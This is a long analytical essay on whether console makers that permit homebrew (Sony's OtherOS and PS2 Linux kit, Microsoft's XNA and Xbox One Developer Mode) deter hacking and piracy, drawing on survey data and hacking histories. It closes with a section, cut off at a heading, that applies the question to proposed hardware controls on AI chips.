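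## What surveys and usage figures show about demand for homebrew

Steil chose the motives in his table himself. More than two years before he first showed it, Schulz and Wagner at the University of Munich had asked people who modified their Xboxes why they did it. In *Outlaw Community Innovations* (2008), they called their survey the first of such communities, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since.

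### The Xbox survey

Schulz and Wagner began with six long interviews, including ones with the designer of a modchip and the administrators of two websites, Xbox-Scene, which covered every kind of modification, and the Xbox Linux Project's site. They then advertised an anonymous questionnaire on both sites from 15 March to 3 April 2005. They received 2,256 responses, all from men and boys, with an average age of 23. More than half lived in North America. About 20 per cent had written unauthorised code for the console, and the rest only used other people's.

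The respondents were self-selected, and Schulz and Wagner could not calculate a response rate because they didn't know how many people used the sites. They found no significant differences between the first and last tenths of the responses, but that comparison can't show how visitors who ignored the questionnaire differed from those who answered it. The survey also missed people who had a console modified but never visited either site, and there were probably many of them. According to Schaefer's *Modchips*, one manufacturer sold between 300,000 and 400,000 chips for the first Xbox, an estimated 35 per cent of the market. That would make about a million chips in all, or 400 to 500 for each respondent. The respondents were presumably also keener than the average buyer.

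Almost all respondents (94.6 per cent) had installed Xbox Media Center, a free homebrew program for playing films and music. Only 36.0 per cent had installed Linux, even though Schulz and Wagner recruited partly through the Linux project's site, and 6.9 per cent had installed an office suite. Most respondents used their consoles mainly for games, films and music, though those who wrote code were more likely to use theirs as ordinary computers.

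Schulz and Wagner concluded that people modified the Xbox mainly to gain functions that Microsoft had left out. An unmodified Xbox played DVDs only if its owner bought an extra accessory, and it offered little help with a large music collection. But what people installed is weak evidence of why they modified the console. The media centre was free to anyone with a modchip, so someone who had bought the chip to play copied games would probably have installed it too. Schulz and Wagner also found that 83.8 per cent had fitted larger hard disks and took this as a sign that people stored films and music, but copied games need space as well.

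When they asked about motives directly, piracy mattered about as much as the fun of hacking:

| Reason rated important or very important | Code writers | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Fun of hacking computer systems | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| Playing pirated games | 57.8% | 66.1% |

On average, respondents owned about 53 games, of which only 13 were originals. A few large collections may have raised the average, but these figures still suggest that the community was interested in piracy.

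The most popular homebrew program was a media player, which a console maker can supply without letting owners run their own code. Microsoft built many features that began as homebrew into the Xbox 360, and Schaefer reported that homebrew developers almost completely abandoned Microsoft's platform when that console arrived. He also gave other reasons, including the developers' dislike of Microsoft's programming tools. Pirates still got past the 360's disc drive within months, so the developers' departure did not protect Microsoft from copied games.

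### The people who wrote code

The 447 code writers matter more to the argument about OtherOS than the other 1,800 or so respondents, because only people who can write code are likely to break a console's security. They were more interested than the others in hacking for its own sake and less interested in piracy, and both differences were statistically significant. But well over half of them considered pirated games an important reason to modify an Xbox, which is evidence against the idea that people who write homebrew want only homebrew. I trust this finding more than what hackers tell reporters, because the questionnaire was anonymous and an honest answer carried little legal risk.

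Many respondents had more than one motive. The percentages for code writers in the table add up to 135.9, so at least 35.9 per cent must have rated both fun and pirated games as important. Schulz and Wagner found no significant difference between code writers' attitudes to copyright and those of other people.

The answers about fun are harder to interpret, because "having fun hacking computer systems", the motive in the survey, could describe someone who enjoys programming or someone who enjoys breaking a console's security. When Schulz and Wagner asked the code writers why they created software for the Xbox, 96 per cent said it was fun, 88 per cent wanted to improve their programming skills, and 87 per cent liked solving problems together. A console that permits Linux offers all of this to someone who enjoys programming, but it doesn't satisfy someone who enjoys breaking security, and it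 may give him a better starting point for an attack, as it did for Hotz.

The code writers' projects give a better idea of what permission might have changed. The last column below is a judgement about a system with the same limits as OtherOS, not a result of the survey:

| Type of project | Share of code writers | Possible under a system like OtherOS? |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia programs | 45% | Mostly |
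| Games | 32% | Not if the project altered licensed games |
| Security hacks and tools | 22% | No |
| Moving Linux to the Xbox | 15% | Yes, with most of the work already done |
| Network programs | 13% | Yes |
| Dashboards, which replace the console's menus | 14% or 46% | No |

Dashboards have two figures because Schulz and Wagner's chart and text give different numbers. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the average code writer had worked on 2.67 projects.

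Schulz and Wagner described the games projects as add-ins for licensed titles. Making these requires access to the part of the console that runs commercial games, which Sony's hypervisor kept separate from Linux. A more recent example is SciresM, a hacker who said in Nintendo Life's *Hacker praises Nintendo's Switch security efforts but says console is completely compromised* (2018) that his group wanted a healthy homebrew community, and that his personal goal was to edit Pokémon save files and run altered Pokémon games on the Nintendo Switch. He said he had no interest in piracy. Even so, Linux in a sealed-off part of the console would have been no use to him.

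The 22 per cent who worked on security hacks and tools were about 98 people, or 4 per cent of the whole sample. Their motives matter most, because people with their skills determine when a console is hacked. Probably fewer than 98 of them could find a new flaw. The Xbox had first been hacked about three years earlier, so a "tool" might only have made a known hack more convenient. The people who found the original flaws may not have answered the questionnaire. Schulz and Wagner did not report this group's motives separately, so its members may have cared more or less about piracy than the other code writers.

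Nobody asked the respondents what they would have done if Microsoft had allowed Linux. Someone who wanted both Linux and free games might not have attacked a console that already ran Linux, because the games alone weren't worth months of work. They might also have attacked it anyway. Their survey answers would be the same in either case.

Schaefer found direct evidence that the same people worked on homebrew and on commercial modchips. In August 2005, ten development kits for the unreleased Xbox 360 disappeared from a warehouse in Germany. Investigators found that gaming shops had passed them on to curious hackers. One, an Austrian, belonged to the SmartXX modchip team and also contributed to the non-commercial Xbox Linux Project. A second hacker, in England, belonged to a different modchip team, Xecuter. Official Linux support would have removed one of the Austrian's reasons to attack the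 Xbox, but his team would still have had modchips to sell.

Other hobbyists reject this trade. SciresM criticised Team Xecuter for trying to profit from a flaw in the Switch, and thought its modchip added nothing of value to the community. A console maker might therefore win over at least some skilled people completely, though neither the survey nor the police inquiry shows how many.

### Case studies and a questionnaire from Sony

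Before the survey, most studies of these communities were case studies. In *Innovations from the underground*, Mollick (2004) described people who modify closed products as driven by "utility, curiosity, or, occasionally, anger". He advised companies in *Tapping Into the Underground* (MIT Sloan Management Review), after following message boards and interviewing hackers, outside analysts and company employees. He divided hackers into "elites", who work out how a system operates, and "kiddies", who use the elites' tools without really understanding them.

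Schulz and Wagner tested this division, and their results only partly support it. Mollick thought the elites wanted to discover things rather than steal, and let others use their work because they enjoyed the attention. The code writers in the survey were more interested in hacking for its own sake, but most also cared about pirated games, and only 45 per cent said they wrote software to gain prestige in the Xbox scene. The comparison isn't exact, because writing a media player does not make someone an elite in Mollick's sense.

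Mollick's account of how a hack begins is more useful here. In the discovery stage, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, only "handfuls of users" work on the hack, often directly with one another. If so, a survey of thousands of owners could include almost none of them. Mollick also thought a company could do little to stop a community that found its product worth exploring. He advised companies to plan for their systems to fail and to aim for peaceful coexistence. Steil's advice was similar, but he expected it to make the lock last longer, while Mollick expected companies to gain new products and ideas.

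Flowers (2006) similarly argued in *Harnessing the Hackers* that the internet lets a few gifted people share their work with a much larger group, so those few can affect a company out of all proportion to their number. Two of his cases are about people who modified Sony's products.

The first is Aibo, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999. A hobbyist known as AiboPet wrote software that gave it new abilities, including a program that made it dance. After Sony sent him letters of complaint, he took down the disputed parts of his websites in 2001, and many Aibo owners supported him. Sony withdrew its objections. It released a development kit in 2002 and added free tools very similar to AiboPet's in 2004. Sony gave hobbyists what they wanted and the dispute ended, much as Steil would predict. But Sony was not relying on Aibo's restrictions to stop people from playing copied games, so the case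 is weak evidence about the harder problem a console maker faces.

Soon after Sony launched its handheld console, the PlayStation Portable (PSP), hackers exploited flaws in its early firmware. One of their first tricks was to reach the web through a browser that came inside a game. Sony then added its own browser in a firmware update, but the hacking continued. Sony fixed flaws in each release, and hackers searched the next one for more. The update had given owners one popular feature, but it did not let them run their own programs or copied games.

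These case studies have an important limitation when applied to the PS3, because Mollick and Flowers studied products that hackers had already taken up. Steil's theory is about a product that hackers ignored because they were content, and neither Mollick nor Flowers would have had a reason to include such a product.

According to GamesRadar's *Sony: Why do you hack your PSP?*, Sony later surveyed selected PSP owners about how and why they installed custom firmware, a version of the system software modified by hackers. PlayStation Universe reported that one question was whether doing so made them feel like a "rebel". Sony does not seem to have published the answers. They would have been valuable because the sample did not depend on who visited a hacking website, although owners might have hesitated to admit piracy to Sony.

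### What people did with consoles after a break

Usage figures don't depend on what people are willing to admit. The best one is for the Wii. Members of fail0verflow helped write the Wii's Homebrew Channel, a menu for starting homebrew programs, and in *Console Hacking 2010* they counted a million users among 73 million consoles, or 1.4 per cent. They didn't explain how they counted, and they had some reason to want a large number.

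The figure could overstate or understate demand. Some of the million also played copied games, and may have installed the Homebrew Channel as a step toward doing so. Other owners might have liked homebrew but didn't know it existed or feared damaging the console. An official version with a button in the main menu would presumably have attracted more people. Still, about 99 in 100 owners of the most popular console of its generation didn't use homebrew, even though there was a free and well-made way to run it.

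Nintendo reacted strongly, although only 1.4 per cent of its customers used homebrew. fail0verflow counted nine firmware updates in three years and joked that they had brought "1 real feature", implying that most were meant to shut hackers out. Nintendo was probably more worried about copied games than about homebrew, but it could not easily block one without blocking the other.

The Entertainment Software Association, which represents games companies, made the same point when it opposed a proposal in a US copyright proceeding to let owners hack their consoles legally. It argued that the steps needed to run homebrew are "the very same steps" that allow pirated games, and noted that the repair company iFixit, which supported the proposal, had conceded that hacked consoles can play pirated games. The association had an interest in arguing this, but it is right about most locked consoles, which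 is why Steil wanted makers to offer Linux separately.

In notes from 2015, fail0verflow wrote that its members had supplied nearly everything for homebrew on the Wii, from the exploits to the programming libraries, and that a large community grew up around them. It said that on the PS3 it had released only its exploits and left the community to organise itself, and that as a result almost nobody but pirates used them.

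The group also explained why so few PS3 owners outside the old OtherOS community had wanted AsbestOS, its way of bringing Linux back. There was no driver for the graphics chip, and the processor was slow for ordinary work and awkward to program. OtherOS had similar limits, since it ran on the same processor and Sony had blocked access to the graphics chip. If Linux on these terms appealed to few people in 2010, it probably satisfied few before then, although nobody ever established how many had used it. Some of the decline may reflect the PS3's age, since its processor was less impressive in 2010 than it had been in 2006.

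fail0verflow tried a different order on the Wii U, Nintendo's next console. Before publishing any exploits, it looked for people to work on Linux. Several were interested, but nobody with the right experience took the job on. Other hackers then released exploits, and piracy quickly became one of their main uses.

For the PlayStation 4, the group decided to work on Linux and release no exploits. It expected others to find ways into the console, and offered a loader that would start Linux once they had. Like Steil, the group wanted to stop hobbyists from accidentally helping pirates, and it described Linux as "completely useless for piracy".

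The PlayStation 4 also had more to offer than the PS3. It was similar enough to a PC that the group thought it could get 3D graphics working within months, and thousands of commercial games already ran on Linux. At the time of the notes, the graphics did not yet work properly, and the group had demonstrated Linux by running an emulator for an old handheld console.

This was an attempt to draw skilled effort away from piracy without the maker's help. Its weakness was that Linux could run only after someone had broken the console, and a pirate could use the same exploit. Sony could have offered Linux without an exploit, as it had on the PS3. The notes describe a plan, so they show what experienced hackers believed about each other, but not whether the plan worked. On the Wii U, the same group had already failed to find a single qualified volunteer.

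### Few users and few attackers

All this suggests that most owners don't care about homebrew, and that many who modify their consoles care at least as much about free games. Permitting Linux may still matter, because how long a console's security lasts depends on the effort of skilled attackers, as in the model above. There are so few of them that we can infer little about their preferences from those of owners in general. *Console Hacking 2010* had four speakers. If four such people lose interest in a console because it already runs Linux, the maker may gain years, however many other owners use Linux.

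Demand among ordinary owners matters more for commercial attackers, who need customers. A former modchip maker told Schaefer that a chip could cost $25 to develop and produce and sold for $28, and that a production run was at least 40,000 chips. If the maker with 35 per cent of the Xbox market earned $3 on each chip, it made roughly $1 million. That could pay a few engineers for several years, and it came from owners, most of whom wanted copied games. Permitting Linux would have taken away only the customers who wanted a chip solely to run Linux.

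Hobbyists will work on projects that few other people want. The developer of AsbestOS, for example, spent months restoring and improving Linux support on the PS3, which hardly anyone outside the old OtherOS community wanted. The project isn't evidence of wide public demand, but it shows how much Linux on the PS3 could matter to one person who also helped expose the console's signing keys.

So permitting homebrew could have a large effect on attackers even if few owners want it, but only if the few people able to break a console want what the maker permits. The survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. Only 15 per cent of the code writers had worked on moving Linux to the Xbox, against 32 per cent who had worked on games, and most enjoyed hacking for its own sake. In the model's example with many hobbyists, permission delays a break only if it removes more than a third of the hobbyists'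 effort. Permitting Linux might well do that if it could run media players and games at full speed, but OtherOS had less to offer because it could not use the graphics chip.

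## Other consoles that permitted homebrew

The Xbox survey suggests that permitting homebrew protects a console only if it gives skilled hobbyists something they want. Besides offering OtherOS, Sony sold a Linux kit for the PlayStation 2 and ran a programming scheme for the handheld PlayStation Vita. Microsoft let hobbyists write games for the Xbox 360, and later let anyone turn an ordinary Xbox One into a development machine. Hackers broke the PlayStation 2, Vita and Xbox 360 within about five years of launch. The Xbox One is the most important case after the PS3 because it went on sale in November 2013 and nobody publicly took full control of it until March 2026.

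### The PlayStation 2 Linux kit

Sony first sold the kit in Japan in 2001, a little over a year after the PlayStation 2 launched there, and brought it to North America and Europe in 2002. It included a hard disk, a network adapter, a keyboard and a mouse. It cost about $200 in the United States, roughly the price of the console by then. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, recalled that Sony sold it only over the internet.

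Unlike OtherOS, the kit let programmers use the graphics chip directly and gave them manuals for it. But Sony's software still controlled the disc drive, and programs written with the kit ran only on consoles that also had the kit, so hobbyists could share their games with very few people.

The kit came too late to keep pirates away, because companies were already selling modchips that made the console accept copied discs. By January 2002 Sony had taken a British seller of the Messiah modchip to court, so the chips preceded the kit in Europe and North America. The order is less clear for the first batch of kits in Japan. This timing fits Domke's view that piracy drove PlayStation 2 hacking.

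Homebrew developers also attacked the PlayStation 2. In 2003 they released an exploit called Independence, which used a doctored file on a memory card to run homebrew without a modchip or the $200 Linux kit. Some developers wanted to write programs that any owner could run, which the kit did not make possible. Steil had said that Linux hackers ignored the console because Sony supported Linux, and that may be true of people who wanted Linux itself.

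Sony's slimmer PlayStation 2 of 2004 had no bay for the hard disk, so it could not use the Linux kit. This resembles the loss of OtherOS on the PS3 Slim. But hackers had already opened the PlayStation 2 to homebrew and piracy by then, so this case can't show whether removing Linux provokes attacks.

### PlayStation Mobile on the Vita

The Vita went on sale in Japan in December 2011. In October 2012 Sony launched PlayStation Mobile, which let small developers write programs for the Vita and some Android phones and test them on their own devices. Sony charged $99 a year at first and dropped the fee in 2013. Developers had to write in C#, and their programs ran in a restricted environment without access to the rest of the system. The programs could not use native code, which is written directly for the Vita's processor. Emulators, which imitate older consoles and are among the most popular kinds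 of homebrew, usually need native code to run fast enough.

The hacker Yifan Lu found a way to run native code on the Vita from inside PlayStation Mobile, and kept the method private for a long time. After Sony announced in 2015 that it would close the service, he released the exploit, called Rejuvenate, in June, shortly before the closure began. It allowed the Vita to run native homebrew but not copied Vita games.

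The closure therefore prompted Lu to release Rejuvenate, though not necessarily out of anger. The exploit depended on developer tools that Sony was about to withdraw, so it would soon have been useless if he had kept it secret. Hotz had reasoned similarly when he published his first exploit after Sony left OtherOS out of the Slim. But Hotz finished his exploit only after that change, whereas Lu already had his when Sony announced the closure.

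A fuller break, HENkaku, followed in July 2016. It started from the Vita's web browser and did not need PlayStation Mobile. Its developers wanted homebrew, but within weeks other people had released a tool for copying Vita games. Steil described this sequence, in which pirates take advantage of hobbyists' work. In this case, Sony's permission had not satisfied the hobbyists.

Another reason the Vita had few attackers, unrelated to permission, was that it sold poorly. The description of Lu's 2018 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress expressed regret that the Vita was "such a niche device" and hope that more people would take it up.

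### From the Xbox 360 to Developer Mode

In 2007 Andrew Huang, the hacker who had extracted a secret key from the first Xbox, helped Felix Domke report his Xbox 360 exploit to Microsoft, which then invited them to give a talk. Huang, writing as bunnie in *Important Clarifications*, said they had used the opportunity to tell Microsoft that locking out Linux "will never work". He believed the company had listened and that its future devices might permit homebrew.

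Microsoft already allowed a little homebrew on the Xbox 360. From late 2006, its XNA tools let hobbyists write games in C# and, for $99 a year, run them on a console. One reader of Huang's post called XNA the beginning of "the perfect homebrew system". Another objected to paying at all, and asked whether Xbox Media Center, the most popular program in the survey, could have existed under XNA's rules.

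XNA did not prevent either kind of break on the Xbox 360. Pirates had got past the disc drive months before XNA came out, and hackers took full control of the console while XNA was still available. But XNA offered much less than Linux, so it is a weak test of what a more generous system might have done.

Before the Xbox One launched, Marc Whitten, a vice-president at Xbox, told Shacknews that "the box you get at retail can be a dev kit, period" (*Every retail Xbox One can become a dev kit, everyone can self-publish*). A dev kit is a version of a console that studios use to test unfinished games, and makers normally lend or sell it only to approved companies. In July 2014, a Microsoft employee reportedly told a conference that Microsoft had abandoned the plan. The company denied this to Engadget and said it remained committed to finding a solution for "developers and hobbyists" (*Microsoft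 not scrapping plans for retail Xbox Ones to act as development*, 2014).

The feature, called Developer Mode, arrived on 30 March 2016, 28 months after the Xbox One went on sale. Microsoft's *Dev Mode Activation* (2016) gives that date as the release date of the app that switches the mode on.

### What Developer Mode permits and withholds

To use Developer Mode, an owner has to install the app, register as a developer with Microsoft, and enter a code on its website. The console can then restart in either mode. In Developer Mode it runs the owner's own programs but no retail games or apps, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, and each developer account has a limited number of activations. The terms in Microsoft's *Xbox One Developer Mode Activation Program* allow owners to test and demonstrate apps in development on up to three consoles at a time, but do not mention running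 homebrew for its own sake.

In practice many people used it for that. Commenters on Hacker News described installing emulators in Developer Mode, and one said that an unmodified Xbox One could do most of what a modified original Xbox had done, apart from playing pirated games. Kodi, formerly called Xbox Media Center, was in Microsoft's store, so owners could install it without Developer Mode.

The permission still had limits that hobbyists disliked. One commenter on Hacker News complained that:

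- programs in Developer Mode could use only part of the console's memory;
- registration required government identification;
- Microsoft would not activate the mode on consoles it had banned from its online services.

One user made these complaints, although another also mentioned having to share personal identification. Commenters remembered paying $20 or $100 to register and said registration had since become free. The commenter who listed the limits would have preferred a hack, which could use all the memory and make banned consoles useful again. Another wanted to turn his Xbox One into a small Linux server, which Developer Mode does not allow. So some people who knew about the official route still wanted a hack.

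Developer Mode also gave attackers less help than OtherOS had. According to XboxOneResearch's *FAQ*, written by hobbyists who study the console, an Xbox One loads different secret keys in each mode. In Developer Mode, it never loads the keys that decrypt retail games, so someone who breaks out of a homebrew program does not find them in memory. The hypervisor enforces this separation, and homebrew programs run inside an additional restricted environment. People could still use Developer Mode to explore the system, and the FAQ links to scripts that use an administrator account there to turn off Microsoft's data collection. But nobody is known to have used Developer Mode to break the console's retail side.

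In the earlier model, permitting homebrew is worthwhile if it reduces the effort attackers put in by a larger proportion than it reduces the work an attack requires. Developer Mode probably saved attackers very little work, so it could have been worthwhile for Microsoft even if it satisfied only a minority of hobbyists.

### Whether Microsoft meant to divide hobbyists from pirates

If Microsoft designed Developer Mode to keep hobbyists from helping pirates, it was following Steil's advice almost exactly. The main evidence for this intent is a Hacker News commenter's recollection of a talk in which a Microsoft developer described the mode as an intentional deterrent. A user of the forum site lemm.ee wrote, without citing a source, that separating pirates from homebrewers was a big part of why the Xbox One never had piracy. In the university slides *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console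 Security*, Tsang suggests Developer Mode as a compromise that might delay hacks, but offers no evidence that it did.

The commenter was probably thinking of Tony Chen, who gave a well-known talk on the Xbox One's security in 2019. The abstract of *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) says the talk will cover the console's hardware and software defences, but it does not mention Developer Mode. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a fairly detailed summary by someone who attended the talk that October, does not mention it either. Chen may still have made the remark in passing, since neither an abstract nor a summary records everything a speaker says.

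According to 3mdeb's summary, Chen gave two reasons an owner might attack an Xbox: to cheat in online games or to play pirated ones. Homebrew was not one of them. Microsoft may have already dealt with hobbyists through Developer Mode, or it may never have considered them much of a threat.

Chen would have been a good source on the original plan but a weaker one on the finished feature. According to his profile on Microsoft's website, he led Xbox One security development from 2011 to 2013, when Whitten made his promise, and moved to the company's operating-system team in 2014, two years before Developer Mode opened.

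Microsoft's public reasons were commercial. Whitten linked the plan to letting independent developers publish their own games. At the 2016 launch, Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, described Windows as an open system for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016) interpreted this as a response to Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, who had just attacked Microsoft's new app system as closed.

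A company might prefer not to say that it built a feature to pacify hackers, so the lack of a public statement doesn't prove much. Huang's account shows that people inside Microsoft had heard the argument six years before the Xbox One came out. But it remains unconfirmed that Microsoft meant Developer Mode to deter hacking, and the aim of attracting developers is enough to explain the feature. Developer Mode could have drawn hobbyists away from hacking whether or not anyone at Microsoft intended it to.

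### The break of March 2026

Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, which he called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in Florida. The attack uses voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply so that a processor skips or misreads an instruction.

Gaasedelen targeted the Xbox One's boot ROM, a small program, built permanently into the chip, that starts the console and checks the next piece of software. The attack needs two precisely timed glitches. One makes the security processor skip the steps that set up its memory protection. The other disrupts a data-copying instruction while the processor is reading the start of a file, making the processor jump to the attacker's code. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relayed a report that the attack lets someone run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games. Microsoft can't fix the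 flaw with an update because nobody can rewrite the boot ROM.

The attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). It also requires several changes to the console's hardware. In principle it opens the 2013 model to homebrew and piracy, but few owners could have carried it out in March 2026. In that respect it was closer to Hotz's first exploit than to PS Jailbreak. TechSpot (2026) reported speculation that somebody might turn it into a modchip.

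Gaasedelen said he did it for the challenge. He wanted to learn what it is like to "hunt dragons" by attempting something that many people had dismissed as impossible. Woods (2026), in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally*, quoted him calling the hacking of a new console a "rite of passage". The abstract of his talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), ended by suggesting that the word "unhackable" was starting to sound like a challenge. He had no obvious reason to hide an interest in piracy, because the Xbox One offered little to pirates more than five years after its successor came out.

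His career also supports the explanation. He works for a security company called RET2, and *Streaming Zero-Fi Shells to Your Smart Speaker* (Dates and Gaasedelen, 2025) describes how he and a colleague broke into a smart speaker for a hacking contest. Someone like that wants a hard target, so Developer Mode could not have satisfied him.

Other hackers had already got past some of the console's protection in 2024, when they published Collateral Damage, which took over the part of the system that runs apps. It started from an app in Microsoft's own store, so it did not rely on Developer Mode. One of its developers wrote on Hacker News that it was not a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the more powerful system underneath. The developer added that the team had not expected it to expose decrypted games.

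However, a fan of an old console edition of Minecraft wrote on Hacker News that people used Collateral Damage to copy games from the Xbox One, and that his friends then got that edition running on a PC. They wanted a game that was not otherwise available on PC. Like the hacker who wanted to alter Pokémon games on the Switch, they needed access to commercial software, which Developer Mode did not allow.

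### Why the Xbox One lasted

Microsoft put far more effort into protecting the Xbox One than Sony had into the PS3. Chen's team assumed that the owner might be the attacker and could tamper with everything outside the main chip, including the memory and the hard disk. It trusted only the chip, because the chip's parts were too small to alter cheaply. A separate security processor controlled start-up, and each secret key was available only at the stage that needed it. According to RE//verse, the keys also changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker read the next.

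Microsoft aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make attacks impossible, 3mdeb reported. That target makes sense against pirates, who can compare the cost of a hack with the price of the games. It has little effect on people who break consoles as a hobby, because, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out, they don't have to justify the expense. The person who eventually succeeded was one of these hobbyists.

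Microsoft continued to strengthen the hardware. Weston's slides, *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), listed protection against glitching among the features of the Xbox One X, eight years before Gaasedelen's talk. Gaasedelen's attack did not work on that model.

Others think that few people wanted to hack the console. Hacker News commenters often argue that most Xbox One games were also available on PCs, often in better versions, so pirates could pirate them there. They name Halo 5 and a few Forza racing games as exceptions. The PC versions probably reduced interest among people who already owned a gaming PC. But tens of millions of people owned an Xbox One, and the PC versions don't explain why those who owned only the console wouldn't have wanted free games on it. Cheap open computers had also become common by then, which gave hobbyists less reason to hack any console.

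Another commenter in the same discussion disagreed that nobody had cared. He wrote that the people who had defeated the Xbox 360 badly wanted to attack its successor, but "they were just outgunned". Gaasedelen also mentioned failed attempts by researchers, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked for the First* (2026). Neither counted the attempts, but both accounts make it harder to believe that the console stayed unhacked mainly because everyone ignored it.

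The timing also supports the hardware explanation. Nobody broke the Xbox One in the 28 months before Developer Mode existed, whereas pirates got past the 360's disc drive in about six months. Whitten's promise weakens this evidence a little, because hobbyists who expected an official route might have waited for it, but pirates had no such reason to wait and they failed too.

Sony's PlayStation 4 is a rough comparison for the Xbox One. It went on sale in the same month, used a similar AMD processor, and never allowed homebrew. From early 2018, people with older firmware could run copied games on it, so it went a little over four years without piracy, about a third as long as the Xbox One. Chen was wrong when he claimed in 2019 that the PlayStation 4, like the Xbox One, had gone nearly six years without a hack that enabled piracy.

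Developer Mode might explain part of the difference, but so might Microsoft's stronger protection or the PlayStation 4's greater popularity or larger number of exclusive games. The protection is the best-supported explanation. When attackers used Collateral Damage to reach one layer of the Xbox One, the layers beneath it still kept them out, and Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments before he could get below them all. Developer Mode probably kept some hobbyists from joining the effort, but there is no way to tell how many or how much they would have contributed.

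A Hacker News commenter who thought hackers were making excuses proposed the Switch 2 as a test. Nintendo released the console in 2025 without permitting homebrew, and he predicted that it would still be unbroken in 2035 because of its hardware. If he is right, strong protection can keep a popular console with many exclusive games secure for a decade even if its maker doesn't permit homebrew.

### Granting permission and taking it away

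This table compares the four consoles. The last two columns give the dates on which people could play copied games and run code outside the permitted route.

| Console | Permitted | Withheld | Cost to the owner | Copied games | Owners' own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | Linux, from 2001–02 | Control of the disc drive; sharing programs with owners who lacked the kit | About $200 | By early 2002 | By 2003 |
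| Xbox 360 | C# games, from late 2006 | Linux and native code | $99 a year | May 2006 | About a year after launch by Steil's count; practical from about 2009 |
| PlayStation Vita | C# programs, 2012–15 | Native code | $99 a year, later free | 2016 | 2015 in part, 2016 fully |
| Xbox One | Apps, from 2016 | Retail games, Linux and some memory | $20 or $100 by users' accounts, later free | No practical method by March 2026 | 2024 in part, 2026 fully on one model |

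Permitting homebrew did not delay piracy on the PlayStation 2 or the Xbox 360. Pirates could run copied games through the disc drive without hobbyists' help, and they were doing so before most owners could use the official homebrew. The Vita had no such easy route, and copied games became practical there only after hobbyists had broken the system's security. A console maker can therefore expect permitting homebrew to slow piracy only if pirates need hobbyists' help and the permitted homebrew keeps hobbyists from breaking the system. PlayStation Mobile did not keep them from breaking the Vita.

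The evidence that permitting homebrew delays hobbyists from breaking a console is not much better. Hobbyists broke the PlayStation 2 about a year after its Linux kit reached the West, and they broke the Vita from inside the permitted system. In both cases they had good reasons to want more than the maker allowed. The Xbox One's Developer Mode offered emulators at a low price, and no homebrew break followed for eight years, but the console's hardware alone could explain that.

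Permitting homebrew may also delay a break by giving attackers a foothold in a well-isolated part of the console, where they could waste their time. One commenter on Hacker News thought this had happened on the PS3. He wrote that many early hackers attacked the hypervisor from OtherOS, although the hypervisor was one of the stronger parts of the system and the USB flaw in GameOS would have been much easier to exploit. He gave no names, and his account contradicts fail0verflow's claim that nobody had been trying. But PS Jailbreak did bypass OtherOS entirely, and an attack on the Xbox One could likewise bypass Developer Mode.

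Withdrawing permission for homebrew differs from never granting it, mainly because people may already have built exploits on what the maker allowed. While the official route is open, they have some reason to keep those exploits private, because publishing them could lead the maker to close that route. Once the maker announces that it will close anyway, that reason disappears. Lu released Rejuvenate under those conditions, and Hotz gave a similar reason for publishing his first exploit.

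The evidence that withdrawing homebrew support creates new attackers is thinner, and comes mostly from what fail0verflow said about OtherOS. Microsoft nearly provided another case when some owners of the Xbox Series X and S found their Developer Mode accounts disabled. Input's *Microsoft just secretly killed one of Xbox's best features* asked why the company would "re-incentivize people to hack its own products". Jason Ronald, a director at Xbox, replied that routine maintenance had disabled the accounts by mistake. TechRadar's *Xbox dev mode isn't going anywhere, despite emulation concerns* reported that he told users Microsoft did not intend to remove the feature. The company began restoring the accounts.

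## Whether permitted uses would reduce attempts to bypass controls on AI chips

A console maker forbids all unlicensed software and then decides what to permit. By contrast, anyone who buys or rents an AI chip, a processor used to train and run artificial intelligence, can already run almost any program on it, and the proposals for controlling these chips would take particular uses away. A governed AI chip would have built-in mechanisms that verify or limit where it runs, who uses it or what they use it for. If Steil's advice carries over, its designers should restrict lawful owners as little as possible, because every capable owner with a grievance may add to the circumvention pressure, the total skilled effort that people put into defeating the restrictions.

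### The proposed controls

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and most of those chips are Nvidia's. Governed chips could help to enforce these rules, or future agreements between countries about AI development. The main proposals are:

- Location verification, which checks what country a chip is in. Nvidia's version estimates this from how long messages take to travel between the chip and the company's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).
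- Offline licensing, which disables a chip unless it holds a current licence from a regulator. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips with some fairly common security features could support this within a year.
- A "fixed set", which lets a chip work only with a certain group of others, so that nobody can join thousands of them to train a very large model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing this and offline licensing now, without waiting for more ambitious designs.

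The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its computations and can enforce agreed rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). FlexHEGs are still a proposal. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated that a version built into the chips would displace older hardware in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on it.

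Built-in controls can also expand what people are allowed to do. The research institute RAND published a working paper on them in January 2024. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, gives the aim as finding technical ways to "exempt items" from export controls. A chip that cannot join a large cluster might be safe to sell to a buyer who could otherwise get no chips.

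### The position in December 2026

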